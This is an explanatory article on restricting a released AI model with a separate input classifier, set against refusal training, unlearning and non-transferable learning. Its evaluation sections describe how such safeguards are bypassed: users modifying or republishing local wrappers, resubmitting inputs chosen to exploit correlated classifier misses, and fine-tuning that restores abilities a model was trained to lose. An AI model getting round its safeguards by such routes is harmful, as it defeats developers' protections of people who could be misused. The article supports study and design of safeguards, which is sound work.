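# Adding a separate classifier to a released AI model so that it refuses sensitive inputs

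## What does it mean to put an acceptability check in front of a released model?

An acceptability check is a separate classifier that determines whether an AI model may process a given input. The developer ships the check and the model, called the base model, inside one program, the wrapper. The wrapper runs the check first and calls the base model only if the input passes. Otherwise, it returns a refusal to the user. This design suits a developer who wants to release a model, but not for every use. The inputs that the developer wants the released system to refuse are called the refused class.

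Suppose a program turns a still picture into a short video in which the subject talks and turns its head. The developer is happy for people to animate oil paintings, statues, cartoon characters and dogs, but not photographs of real people, because anyone could then make a stranger appear to say things they never said. Photographs of real people are therefore the refused class, and the check has to recognise them before the animation starts.

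A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of learned numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. During training, another program feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. The animation model might learn from video clips by generating the rest of each clip from its first frame. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller set of new examples, for instance to make its results look better on hand-drawn cartoons. These are the usual meanings, close to those in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A classifier is a model that takes an input and returns a score for how strongly the input appears to belong to some category.

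### The rule

Write f for the base model, c for the check and t for a threshold that the developer picks. For an input x, the wrapper w returns:

> w(x) = f(x), if c(x) < t
>
> w(x) = a refusal, if c(x) ≥ t

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold t is 0.5. A holiday snapshot scores 0.93 and the wrapper refuses it. An oil portrait scores 0.08 and the wrapper animates it. Both decisions are right. But a photograph of a wax figure might score 0.61 and be refused even though it is permitted, and a faded print of somebody's grandfather might score 0.40 and go through when it should be refused. The miss rate is the share of the refused class that scores below t, and the false-refusal rate is the share of permitted inputs that score t or above. Lowering t never raises the miss rate or lowers the false-refusal rate, so a developer who can adjust only the threshold has to trade one error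 for the other.

The rule does not change the base model f, which has the same weights with or without the wrapper and would still animate the snapshot if called directly. The restriction lies only in the order of two steps in a program, so its effectiveness depends largely on who controls that program.

Researchers studied this arrangement long before faked videos became a concern. Work on models that may decline to answer, or "machine learning with a reject option", goes back to 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys this work and describes a "separated rejector", a stand-alone filter that passes an example to the main model when the filter's score is above zero and otherwise returns nothing. If that score is t − c(x), the two formulas are identical.

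The advantages listed in the survey also apply here. A separated rejector works with any main model, and a developer can train it independently and add it to an existing model. It saves computing because rejected inputs never reach the main model, and it makes the reason for a refusal clear. The main drawback listed is that the rejector often performs worse than it could, because it shares no information with the main model and cannot always learn from that model's mistakes.

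That drawback matters less here because the check has a different purpose. The rejectors in the survey exist to catch inputs that the main model would probably get wrong, whereas the animation developer refuses the snapshot because the model would get it right and produce a convincing video. Whether a picture shows a real person is a fact about the picture, so the check can in principle determine it without any information about f. But f's errors don't help show where the refused class begins and ends, so the developer has to draw that line and then find examples on both sides of it.

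### What the check is not

Developers can restrict a model in at least four other ways, and it is easy to mistakenly attribute the properties of one of them to the check.

A model can learn to refuse by itself through refusal training, which fine-tunes it on examples of declined requests. In Hendrickx and colleagues' terms, the result is an "integrated" rejector, because the same model answers and declines, with no identifiable component that only declines. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones that monitor and control a system in use.

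An output filter checks the finished video instead of the photograph. The base model has to run before the filter can reject anything, which uses more computation, but the filter has more information to use. That information may add little in the animation program, since a face that shows in the video was usually visible in the photograph. It can help much more with a model that answers questions, because a harmless-looking question may draw a harmful answer. Input and output filters are easy to combine, and Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly deploy safety-trained models with both.

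A licence term can forbid a use, but it doesn't change what the software does. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience project, is an example in the same report. Anyone can download its weights, data and code, under a licence that restricts how they may use them. Such a term can support a lawsuit and may deter a company with lawyers, but a user who ignores it still gets the video.

An access rule restricts who may use the model, regardless of what they feed into it. In an article for MIT Technology Review, Aviv Ovadya, founder of the Thoughtful Technology Project, contrasted this with limiting what users can do with a tool. Synthesia, a video-synthesis company, was working only with vetted business clients, whereas Humen let people use its tool but offered only a limited set of movements for the person in the video. Access rules can go well beyond one-time vetting. Under Shevlane's "structured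 access", as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, the developer provides a capability through a controlled interface in order to enforce policies, watch for abuse and withdraw access later. An acceptability check has no such information about users, so it refuses a film-maker with an actor's signed consent just as it refuses a fraudster with a photograph from the internet.

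### Where the check runs

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through the cloud or a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. For an acceptability check, most of these distinctions matter less than who owns the computer that runs the wrapper and what that owner can read on it. Three forms of release cover the cases.

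| Form of release | Where the check runs | What the user can see | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer's servers | The videos and refusals that come back | Only the pictures sent in |
| Compiled program | The user's computer | A working program and its data files, without readable source code | In principle any file on the machine, though useful changes take skill |
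| Open code and open weights | The user's computer, or a server the user rents | The source code, the threshold, and the weights of both check and base model | All of it, including the weights, through fine-tuning |

The compiled program is an awkward case that has no level of its own in Solaiman's gradient. A compiler translates readable source code into processor instructions, which people can read only with great effort. A developer who releases only the compiled program obscures how the wrapper works but still hands all of it to the user, because the instructions, the check and the base model's weights must be on the user's machine for the program to run there. Working out what they do requires reverse engineering, and that difficulty is the only difference between this form and open code.

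Bengio and colleagues avoid the term "open source" because most publicly released models come without their training code and data. This hardly matters for the wrapper, since reading the few lines that call the check doesn't require the training data. It matters more that the release is irreversible. A developer can correct a hosted check for all users at once, but copies of downloaded weights stay as they were until their owners choose to update them.

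A model can also be released in several forms. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright in the generative-AI supply chain, gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI offered both through a website, DreamStudio, and as a direct download. A check on the website would apply only to people who used the website.

### "Modifiability", and for whom

In February 2019, OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications". *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) describes the reaction. Some researchers supported the decision or at least welcomed the discussion. Prominent critics openly attacked the decision, and one suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype.

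In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, the same two researchers, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), tried to move the debate away from a yes-or-no choice by breaking a release into what the developer releases, when, and to whom. The options for "what" range from a bare idea through papers, trained models, training data and source code to a complete system, and they list "a fully runnable system" separately from "a modifiable system (with varying modifiability)". An acceptability check depends on this distinction, because a user can run the animation program without being able to change it or knowing how.

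In their account of how a capability leads to harm, they again list modifiability among the factors that determine how easily someone can misuse that capability. Their example is a voice-cloning product that makes it difficult to clone a voice without consent, and they ask how hard those limitations are to overcome. They also mention constraints on synthesis itself, such as "ensuring that only particular faces can be generated", but warn that no such measure is perfect and that each is one layer among several.

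A check that accepts only a list of particular faces is stricter than the one in the animation program. It refuses any image it doesn't recognise, so most of its mistakes leave the user without a video. The animation check accepts any image it doesn't recognise as a real person, so the person harmed by a mistake is the one in the picture. But it makes the program far more useful, because nobody has to approve each painting or dog in advance.

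How hard a limitation is to overcome depends on who is trying. An ordinary user runs the program as it came, reads the refusal and picks another picture. A curious user will look for a setting or follow someone else's directions to get past the refusal, but cannot change the code and will not spend a week on it. A determined user has a purpose and either has the skill or can pay for it. Ovadya and Whittlestone divide hazards in a similar way. Ready-to-use software mostly increases misuse by people with little technical ability or weak motives, whereas published models and code help people who already have some ability.

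Several writers think that the first two groups are large. Ovadya argued in MIT Technology Review that protective measures probably work best in hosted services but could still have some value in open-source tools, because many bad actors lack the technical ability to get round them. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, but worry about the highly motivated remainder. Both are judgements, given without figures. The groups can also change, because once a determined user publishes an altered copy that anyone can run, the curious user no longer needs any skill. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "access ratchet" for the general pattern in which wider access to a technology is generally impossible to undo.

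### The banknote detector in Photoshop

Ordinary software had a check of this kind long before the debate over GPT-2. In 2004 Adobe acknowledged that Photoshop CS, the new version of its image editor, contained code to recognise banknotes. According to CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*, an Associated Press report from that year, the company disclosed this after a customer complained in a support forum that the program behaved oddly with a picture of a 20-dollar bill. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* explains that the system prevents customers from opening detailed images of banknotes. As with the wrapper, a separate component examines the picture, and the editor opens it only if the component doesn't flag it.

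A group of 27 central banks and note-printing authorities had developed the component to deter counterfeiting on personal computers. The Bank for International Settlements stressed in *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004) that manufacturers had adopted it voluntarily. The banks kept its workings secret, even from the companies that shipped it, because they feared that counterfeiters would try to defeat it. In a conference talk in May 2004, the Cambridge computer scientist Steven Murdoch noted that the programmers who wrote the software that used the detector did not know its algorithm.

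Although compiling the program kept its source code private, outsiders learned a good deal about the detector from the program's behaviour. Murdoch (2004), in *Software Detection of Currency*, found that Photoshop and a rival editor, Paint Shop Pro, behaved identically on borderline pictures, and concluded that they probably contained the same code. He also noticed that the program decided quickly about plain banknotes and ordinary pictures but took a few extra seconds over borderline ones. From this he guessed that it runs a series of tests that add to a running score, and that it refuses the picture at an upper limit and opens it at a lower one. If he was right, the detector was a score with thresholds, like c and t, except that it could run more tests before deciding. Two years later the method was still not public, but Murdoch (2006), in *Software detection of banknote images*, reported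 further clues from testing pictures and from watching the program as it ran.

The detector had an easier task than the animation check would have, because central banks issue a limited number of banknote designs and know all of them, while nobody has a catalogue of all the world's faces. Customers still filled Adobe's message boards with complaints about censorship and asked whether copyrighted or adult pictures would be blocked next. Gene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, wondered how closely Adobe had been able to examine code it had not written.

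Adobe seems to have worried most about false refusals. The company said it had rejected earlier versions of the detector because they flagged too many innocent pictures. Murdoch could not produce a false refusal in his own tests, and he concluded that the designers had preferred to let some banknotes through.

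## How is the check built, and how often does it err?

The developer of the animation program has no list of what to catch, unlike the central banks behind the Photoshop detector. Somebody therefore has to define the category before the check can learn it from examples.

### Writing down the refused class

The rule "photographs of real people" is hard to apply when labelling pictures. A lifelike oil painting of a serving minister isn't a photograph, but the animated version would make her appear to say things she never said, which is the harm the developer wanted to prevent. A photograph of a dog on a crowded beach may show forty real people, but the program would animate only the dog. A photograph of a film star's professional lookalike shows a real person who may have consented, but the video could still harm the star.

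The developer could refuse any picture in which a living person is recognisable. That covers the painting and arguably the lookalike, but it requires data on who is alive and what they look like. Or the developer could refuse any photorealistic human face above a certain size. This rule lets the dog through and is much easier to learn because it depends only on what is visible in the picture, but it also refuses waxworks and may let through a looser painting of the minister. No choice of threshold fixes a mismatch between the written rule and what the developer wants to refuse, and a check with a miss rate of zero under its rule can still let through every painting of a minister.

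Developers of text checks have the same problem. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a guard model, which checks another model's inputs or outputs, and lists 14 categories of content it should flag. One is defamation, which covers statements "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". Whether a statement is false often depends on facts that aren't in the text.

Rules can also depend on degree. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) includes a policy that treats a text as unsafe if its sensitive material is "explicit, repeated, severe, or dominant", and as safe if the material is brief or incidental. A rule like that would settle the case of the dog on the beach, although somebody still has to judge what counts as dominant. Even with standard definitions, models can miss most of the items with a given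 label. On a public moderation dataset, GPT-5.2 found only 35% of the items labelled as graphic violence, and Gemini found 38% of those labelled as harassment. These figures are for single labels, so a model that didn't label an item as harassment could still have flagged it as something else.

### Collecting examples and near misses

Next the developer needs examples of both permitted and refused pictures. The most useful are borderline cases, such as waxworks and hyperrealistic sculptures that should be permitted, and faded prints and actors in heavy make-up that should be refused. If all the permitted examples were cartoons and all the refused ones were snapshots, a classifier could get a perfect score by detecting the grain of a camera sensor, but it would then refuse photographs of statues and dogs.

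It is easy to give a classifier a shortcut by accident. Khan (2025), in *SafeBench-Seq*, built a check that separates protein toxins from harmless proteins, and chose harmless proteins that matched the toxins in length. Otherwise, the classifier could have sorted many of the proteins by length. After the matching, a classifier that used only length did little better than guessing.

Other shortcuts are harder to see. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares guard models on 1,400 requests, with 100 for each of 11 kinds of harm and 300 harmless ones. For most categories, the researchers wrote 30% of the harmful requests by hand, took 40% from existing collections and had a language model generate the rest. In the first run, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful requests, far more than any other model. The synthetic requests had come from a modified Mistral model.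 After the researchers had an unrelated model paraphrase the 380 synthetic requests, the Mistral score fell to 94%, while no other score changed much. They concluded that the generator had left a statistical fingerprint that a related model could detect. The same risk exists in training, where synthetic examples are common. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for instance, learn from examples that a model generates from written rules.

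### Training the classifier and choosing the threshold

Training then continues until inputs in the refused class tend to score higher than permitted ones. The classifier can be a small network that runs in milliseconds or a fairly large language model. For example, Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting its general model Llama 4 Scout down to 12 billion weights and fine-tuning the result on safety classification. Llama Guard 4 fits on a single graphics processor. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any categories violated, and the probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as the score c(x).

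To choose the threshold t, the developer scores a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples that played no part in training. One way to turn those scores into a threshold is Conformal Risk Control, which Hasan (2026), in *CRC-Screen*, applied to orders for synthetic DNA. Let n be the number of calibration examples in the refused class, k the number of them that score below t, and α the highest miss rate the developer will accept. The method picks the highest t for which

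> (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 55 calibration examples and α = 5%, one miss is allowed because it gives 2/56, or 3.6%, but two are too many because they give 3/56, or 5.4%. The expected miss rate is then at most 5%, as long as new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples.

The extra 1 in the numerator matters when the set is small. With 55 examples, even zero misses gives 1/56, about 1.8%, so the method cannot certify a lower miss rate, however good the classifier is. Certifying a miss rate of one in a thousand takes at least 999 examples. An animation developer who wanted to promise that rate would need at least 999 labelled photographs of real people just to set the threshold.

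### Testing on kinds of input left out of training

The measured error rate is reliable only for pictures from the same source as the developer's collection, and users bring pictures from elsewhere. The usual test, a random split, hides this problem. The developer shuffles all the examples and sets aside perhaps a fifth of them for testing. If the collection contains thirty photographs of one woman, some will land in training and some in the test, and a good score may partly reflect the check having been trained on pictures of her. A harder test leaves a whole kind of picture out of training, such as every passport photograph, and measures how well the check handles that kind.

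Khan ran both tests on 854 proteins, half of them toxins, sorted into 597 clusters so that proteins in different clusters shared at most 40% of their sequence. In the harder test, no cluster appeared in both the training and test data. The table gives the results for the best of three classifiers. AUROC is the chance that a random toxin scores higher than a random harmless protein, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

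| Measure | Random split | Whole clusters left out |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.953 | 0.919 |
| Toxins caught at a false-refusal rate of 1% | 26.7% | 12.1% |
| False-refusal rate when the check catches 95% of toxins | 35.3% | 51.2% |

Khan writes that AUROC falls by roughly 4 to 8 points, but the reported scores show a fall of about 3 for each classifier. But at a threshold strict enough to accept almost all harmless proteins, the share of toxins caught drops by more than half, and catching 95% of toxins would mean refusing about half of the harmless proteins. The second row is very uncertain because the harder test used only 146 proteins. If about half were harmless, a single mistake changes the false-refusal rate by more than a point. Khan's 95% interval for the 12.1% runs from 6.7% to 29.6%.

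The gap also appears in text, with far more data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary testing but 0.912 when Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on it. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The cause was a shortcut much like the camera grain. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could label their examples correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. A classifier trained to name the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. Several standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, did not close the gap. Fomin's classifiers use a language model's internal activity as input instead of the text itself, so they are less separate from the model than an acceptability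 check is. But the flaw comes from how people assemble the data, so a separate check trained on the same collection could learn the same shortcut.

Hasan's experiment used a sample of 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins, leaving out ten biological families, one at a time. A check based only on similarity to known toxins could meet the 5% target only by flagging everything, because toxins from an unfamiliar family resembled the known toxins no more than harmless proteins did. Hasan then added two signals drawn from each protein's written description, a hazard score from a panel of five language models and a measure of how close the description was to those of known toxins. The combined check missed none of the 138 toxins in the ten tests and wrongly flagged one of 276 harmless proteins.

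This is only limited reassurance, because each family contributed between 5 and 29 toxins, and even zero misses out of 29 is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10%. Hasan estimated the effect of an unfamiliar family by comparing the scores in the calibration set with those in the left-out family. Adding that difference to the 5% target raised the guaranteed ceiling on the miss rate to between 24% and 49%, though Hasan calls the estimate of the difference coarse. The test may also have been too easy. A protein counted as a toxin if its database record carried the keyword "Toxin", and the written descriptions included the record's keywords, so part of the task may have been finding the label in the description.

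Measurements like these show how well a particular check handles unfamiliar inputs. Some researchers have used proofs to study whether any check could recognise everything it should refuse.

### What the error rates mean in use

Suppose the finished animation check has a miss rate of 5% and a false-refusal rate of 2%. Users feed the program 1,000,000 pictures, of which 1%, or 10,000, are in the refused class. The check stops 9,500 of these and misses 500. It also refuses 2% of the 990,000 permitted pictures, which is 19,800. That makes 29,300 refusals in total, of which about 32% are correct.

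Most refusals are mistakes here because permitted pictures outnumber refused ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of them is still a large number. If p is the share of inputs in the refused class, m the miss rate and r the false-refusal rate, then

> share of refusals that are correct = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)r]

If 20% of the pictures were in the refused class, about 92% of the same check's refusals would be correct. The developer may not know the actual share in advance, and it can change once people discover what the program is good for.

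Moving the threshold reduces one type of error and increases the other. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic is real. The middle row shows the check just described.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-refusal rate | Missed | Wrongly refused | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 10% | 100 | 99,000 | 9% |
| Middle | 5% | 2% | 500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| High | 20% | 0.2% | 2,000 | 1,980 | 80% |

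Real checks can have a worse tradeoff between catching harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested guard models on prompts about finance, medicine and law. One model, Aegis-Guard-D, caught 43.5% of the harmful prompts when its threshold was set for a false-refusal rate of 1%, and 75.4% when it was set for 5%. If 1% of a million inputs were harmful, moving from the 1% setting to the 5% setting would stop 3,190 more harmful prompts and wrongly refuse 39,600 more harmless ones.

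The best row depends on what happens after a refusal. Companies that make synthetic DNA send flagged orders to a human reviewer, as Hasan notes, so a false alarm takes some staff time. When a program running on a user's own computer refuses an input, nobody reviews the refusal and the user has nobody to appeal to. At a false-refusal rate of 2%, an illustrator who animates fifty drawings a week will have about one wrongly refused each week.

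Published precision, the share of refusals that are correct, can mislead for the same reason. In *VESTIGE*, Chakravertty and Maheshwari (2026) trained a DNA language model to fill in damaged stretches of mammoth genes, then used a small neural network to screen the results for genes that make bacteria harmful. This network is an output filter because it checks what the model produces, but the same arithmetic applies. It was trained on 300-base windows of DNA, 266 from harmful bacterial genes and 626 from elsewhere. In validation, it caught 75.5% of the harmful windows, with a precision of 78.4%.

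That precision comes from a collection in which about 30% of the windows were harmful. If the validation set had the same mix, the false-refusal rate works out to about 9%. At that rate, precision would fall to roughly 8% if only 1% of windows were harmful.

On the reconstructed mammoth DNA, the network flagged 11 of 626 windows (1.76%). Six came from a single gene containing ankyrin repeats, a harmless motif that animals and bacteria share. Three more came from a gene whose chemical composition resembles that of bacterial DNA. Chakravertty and Maheshwari found the same features in their reference elephant genome, so the reconstruction had not introduced them. They conclude that the output is safe to release, which is very plausible because nobody would expect a bacterial toxin in mammoth genes. The low flag rate is little extra evidence of safety, because the network misses about a quarter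 of what it is meant to find, and a check that never flagged anything would have an even lower rate.

### Repeated attempts

A 5% miss rate applies to a single attempt. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for 10 attempts, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60.

In practice, a classifier's errors are correlated. An ordinary classifier gives the same picture the same score every time, so resubmitting it doesn't change the result. Similar pictures also tend to pass or fail together because their errors share causes. For example, if the training set contained few faded prints, the check may miss most faded prints. In the extreme case, faded prints make up 5% of the refused class, and the check misses all of them and nothing else. The miss rate is still 5%, but a user with twenty sharp snapshots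 fails twenty times, while a user with a faded print succeeds on the first try. The 64% figure, which assumes independent errors, is wrong for both users. Once a user starts choosing pictures based on earlier refusals, the average miss rate is also a poor guide to that user's chances.

Errors in the biological checks were clustered. Khan's classifiers separated some toxin families almost perfectly but did much worse on others, and more than half of the false alarms in the mammoth study came from one gene.

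Different checks can also miss the same inputs, so adding a second check may help less than a developer expects. Two checks that each miss 5% of dangerous inputs would together miss only 0.25% if their errors were independent. Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, tested three programs that predict whether two proteins bind, which researchers have proposed as filters for dangerous designs. On 13 known pairs of a viral protein and its human receptor, the programs missed four, five and six. If their errors were independent, all three would be expected to miss the same pair less than once, but they did so three times. All three also missed all four variants of another viral protein. The sample is very small, and it includes no harmless pairs, so it gives no false-refusal rate. An obvious explanation for the overlap is that two of the programs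 depend on the third, AlphaFold 3. One is adapted from it, and the other takes its predicted structures as input.

### What open guard models achieve

Anyone can download a guard model and put it in front of another model, and error rates are available for several guard models. NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4 reproduces figures from an in-house test of output filtering. On English text, the model caught 69% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. It caught 43% of unsafe responses in other languages, 41% when the prompt included one image, and 61% when it included several. If 1% of inputs should be refused and the English rates applied, about 6% of refusals would be correct.

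Newer results look far better. Waibl and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, in its strict mode, detected 94.9% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Its miss rate of 5.1% is close to the 5% in the worked example, and its false-refusal rate is even lower. But the researchers deliberately left out borderline cases, so their results are weak evidence of how the animation check would handle its hardest inputs, such as waxworks and painted ministers. They also tested only 300 harmless requests, too few to rule out a true false-refusal rate of 1%. At that rate, about half of the refusals would be wrong when 1% of inputs are in the refused class.

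Results on other collections are worse. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma, another open guard model, missed 50.2%. Dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose language models, which wrongly flagged about a third of harmless items on average. In two examples from the benchmark, one model flagged a harmless remark that someone made about themselves, and another failed to flag a statement that excluded a group of people without using a slur. Heavy reliance on particular words could explain both errors.

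The differences between these studies are too large for the models alone to explain. Each collection defines safe and unsafe differently and contains a different share of hard cases, so a developer can't assume a published rate will hold for a new product. Some guard models are also unsuited to the job. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* warns that Llama Guard 4 is not designed to classify images on their own and does not support AI-generated images. The animation program receives only a picture, and some users will bring AI-generated ones, so its developer would have to train a different check.

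### The relation to classifiers that abstain

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies selective classifiers, which are models with a reject option. Its system pairs a classifier h with a function g that gives each input a confidence score, and abstains when g(x, h) falls below a threshold.

Researchers judge such a system by its accuracy on the inputs it answers and by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers. If the model h is right on 80% of inputs and the check g ranks all of those above the rest, the system can answer 80% of inputs without a mistake. At 90% coverage, its accuracy can be at most 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. Real systems fall short of this limit, and Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to inherently ambiguous inputs, models that are too simple, scores that rank inputs in the wrong order, finite test sets,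 and conditions that change after training.

The bound concerns accuracy, so it doesn't carry over directly to miss rates, but the causes of error behind it also affect miss rates. A photograph of a very good waxwork may not contain enough information for any classifier to settle the matter. Unfamiliar toxin families are an example of changed conditions. The point about ranking is especially useful to a developer who hopes to improve a check with little effort. Rescaling the scores so that 0.8 means an 80% chance leaves their order unchanged, as long as higher scores stay higher, so the available pairs of miss rate and false-refusal rate stay the same. To get a better pair, the developer needs a classifier that ranks inputs better, for example by scoring the waxwork below the snapshot.

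The score g estimates whether h will be right, whereas c does not take the base model into account. The designer of a selective classifier can choose how much coverage to give up for fewer mistakes, but for the animation check, the pictures users submit determine the ideal coverage. If 1% of them are in the refused class, a perfect check accepts the other 99%.

The larger difference is that a user who submits a photograph of a stranger wants the check to miss it. By contrast, a hospital that uses a selective classifier to read scans wants it to abstain on the doubtful ones, and presumably the patients do too.

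## Why not train the model itself to avoid those inputs?

Instead of adding a check, the animation developer could change the base model so that it no longer makes a convincing video from a photograph of a real person. The advantage is that the restriction is part of the weights, so every copy of them includes it. The developer still needs examples, usually of both refused and permitted inputs.

### Refusal training and unlearning

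Refusal training changes how the model responds to sensitive inputs. For a language model, the developer collects requests the model should refuse, pairs each with a short refusal, mixes these pairs with ordinary requests and useful answers, and fine-tunes the model on the mixture. This gradually makes the model more likely to refuse the sensitive requests and answer the ordinary ones. Without the ordinary requests, the model would probably learn to refuse everything. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, people or another model score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

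An animation model can't refuse in words, so the developer has to choose another output, such as a blank video. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, a survey by Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), describes a similar method for image generators called SOPHON. It trains the generator to produce an array of zeros at every step on refused images.

Unlearning is more ambitious because it is meant to remove the skill itself. The developer prepares a "forget set" from the refused class and a "retain set" of everything the model should still do well. In the simplest version, gradient ascent, the developer reverses ordinary training on the forget set, adjusting the weights to increase the model's error, while training on the retain set as usual.

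Circuit breaking is a more refined version that works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a point of comparison and describes its two goals. Training should keep the activations for retain examples as they were, and turn the activations for forget examples at right angles to their old direction, so that later layers can no longer extract anything useful from them. In the animation model, the activations for a photograph of a real person would then become useless partway through the network, and the video would presumably come out as a smear. The developer can also disturb the activations during training in ways that bring the unwanted output back, and train the model to withstand the disturbance.

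### Non-transferable learning

Most research on training tries to make models work on as many kinds of input as possible. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, set out to do the reverse and make a model fail outside an authorised domain. Their models are image classifiers that name the digit or object in a picture. They split each classifier into a feature extractor Φ, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called a representation, and a final part Ω, which turns the representation into a label. They also need two sets of labelled pictures, a source domain S where the model should work and an auxiliary domain A where it should fail. Training then lowers this loss:

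> L = L_S − min(β, α · L_A · L_dis)
>
> L_dis = min(β′, α′ · MMD(Φ(x_S), Φ(x_A)))

L_S is the model's average error on the source domain. Wang and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label. Lowering L therefore makes the model more accurate on S. L_A is the same error on the auxiliary domain, but it is subtracted, so training increases it.

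L_dis measures how far apart the representations of the two domains are, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD compares pairs of representations z and z′ using k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²), which is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones.

> MMD = (average k within S) + (average k within A) − 2 × (average k between S and A)

The MMD is 0 if the two domains have the same distribution of representations, because the averages cancel, and it approaches 2 if each domain forms a tight cluster far from the other.

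Without the distance term, training could change only Ω. The extractor Φ would still represent a handwritten 7 in much the same way in both domains, so somebody with a few labelled pictures could repair Ω. Because L_A is multiplied by L_dis, wrong answers on A reduce the loss very little unless the representations also separate. In the experiments, α and α′ are both 0.1, so an L_A of 20 and an MMD of 1.5 reduce the loss by 0.1 × 20 × (0.1 × 1.5) = 0.3. With an MMD of 0, the reduction is 0, however wrong the model is on A.

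The limits β and β′, both 1.0, keep the subtracted part from dominating L. Without the outer limit, training could keep lowering L by making the model more and more confidently wrong on A, even if its performance on S suffered. The inner limit has no effect in the formula as printed, because 0.1 times an MMD of at most 2 never reaches 1.

For the animation program, S would contain the paintings, statues, cartoons and dogs, and A would contain the photographs of real people. Wang and colleagues also have a version for developers who cannot collect A. It replaces A with distorted variants of the source pictures, which a second network produces at several distances and in several directions. They hope that a model trained to fail just outside its domain will also fail further out.

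In the original experiments, non-transferable learning worked as intended. A classifier trained normally on digits with coloured backgrounds also classified 97.0% of plain handwritten digits correctly. With non-transferable learning, using the plain digits as the auxiliary domain, that figure fell to 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Accuracy on the coloured-background digits fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%.

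Hong and colleagues later compared five methods of this kind on nine image collections and found a larger loss of accuracy. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 83.0% on the source domain, while the restricted models averaged between 69.6% and 79.0%. The loss was greatest on varied pictures. On DomainNet, which contains photographs, paintings and sketches of the same kinds of object, the original method cut source accuracy from 45.6% to 7.6%. This is worrying for the animation developer, who also has to separate photographs from paintings of similar things.

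They then retrained the restricted models on a tenth of the training data and measured how much accuracy the models regained on the domain where they should fail. An ordinary model, trained only on the source domain, scored 65.7% on that domain. The table shows the highest accuracy that any basic or specialised fine-tuning procedure reached.

| Method | Before retraining | After retraining on permitted data | After retraining on labelled refused data |
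|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% | 58.4% |

Retraining on permitted data is the more informative test because it used no pictures from the refused domain. Four of the five models still came within six points of the ordinary one. A model is unlikely to relearn a domain from pictures of something else, so these four had probably kept most of their ability. SOPHON's designers simulated retraining during training so that the model would resist it, but it still ended up above the ordinary model when the retraining data included refused pictures.

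These are classifiers, and the animation model is a generator. *Patronus* (2025), a paper on protecting text-to-image models, argues that methods for resisting fine-tuning were developed on simple classification and don't carry over readily to generators with several components and extensive pretraining. SOPHON does have a version for generators, but the classifier results apply to the animation program only by analogy.

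### Why the restriction may not generalise

Suppose the photographs the developer trains the model to refuse are all frontal portraits from a collection of press and passport pictures. After training, the model returns a blank video for 99 out of 100 new frontal portraits. The developer then tests it on a photograph of a man at a bus stop, taken from the side, and one of a woman's face reflected in a shop window.

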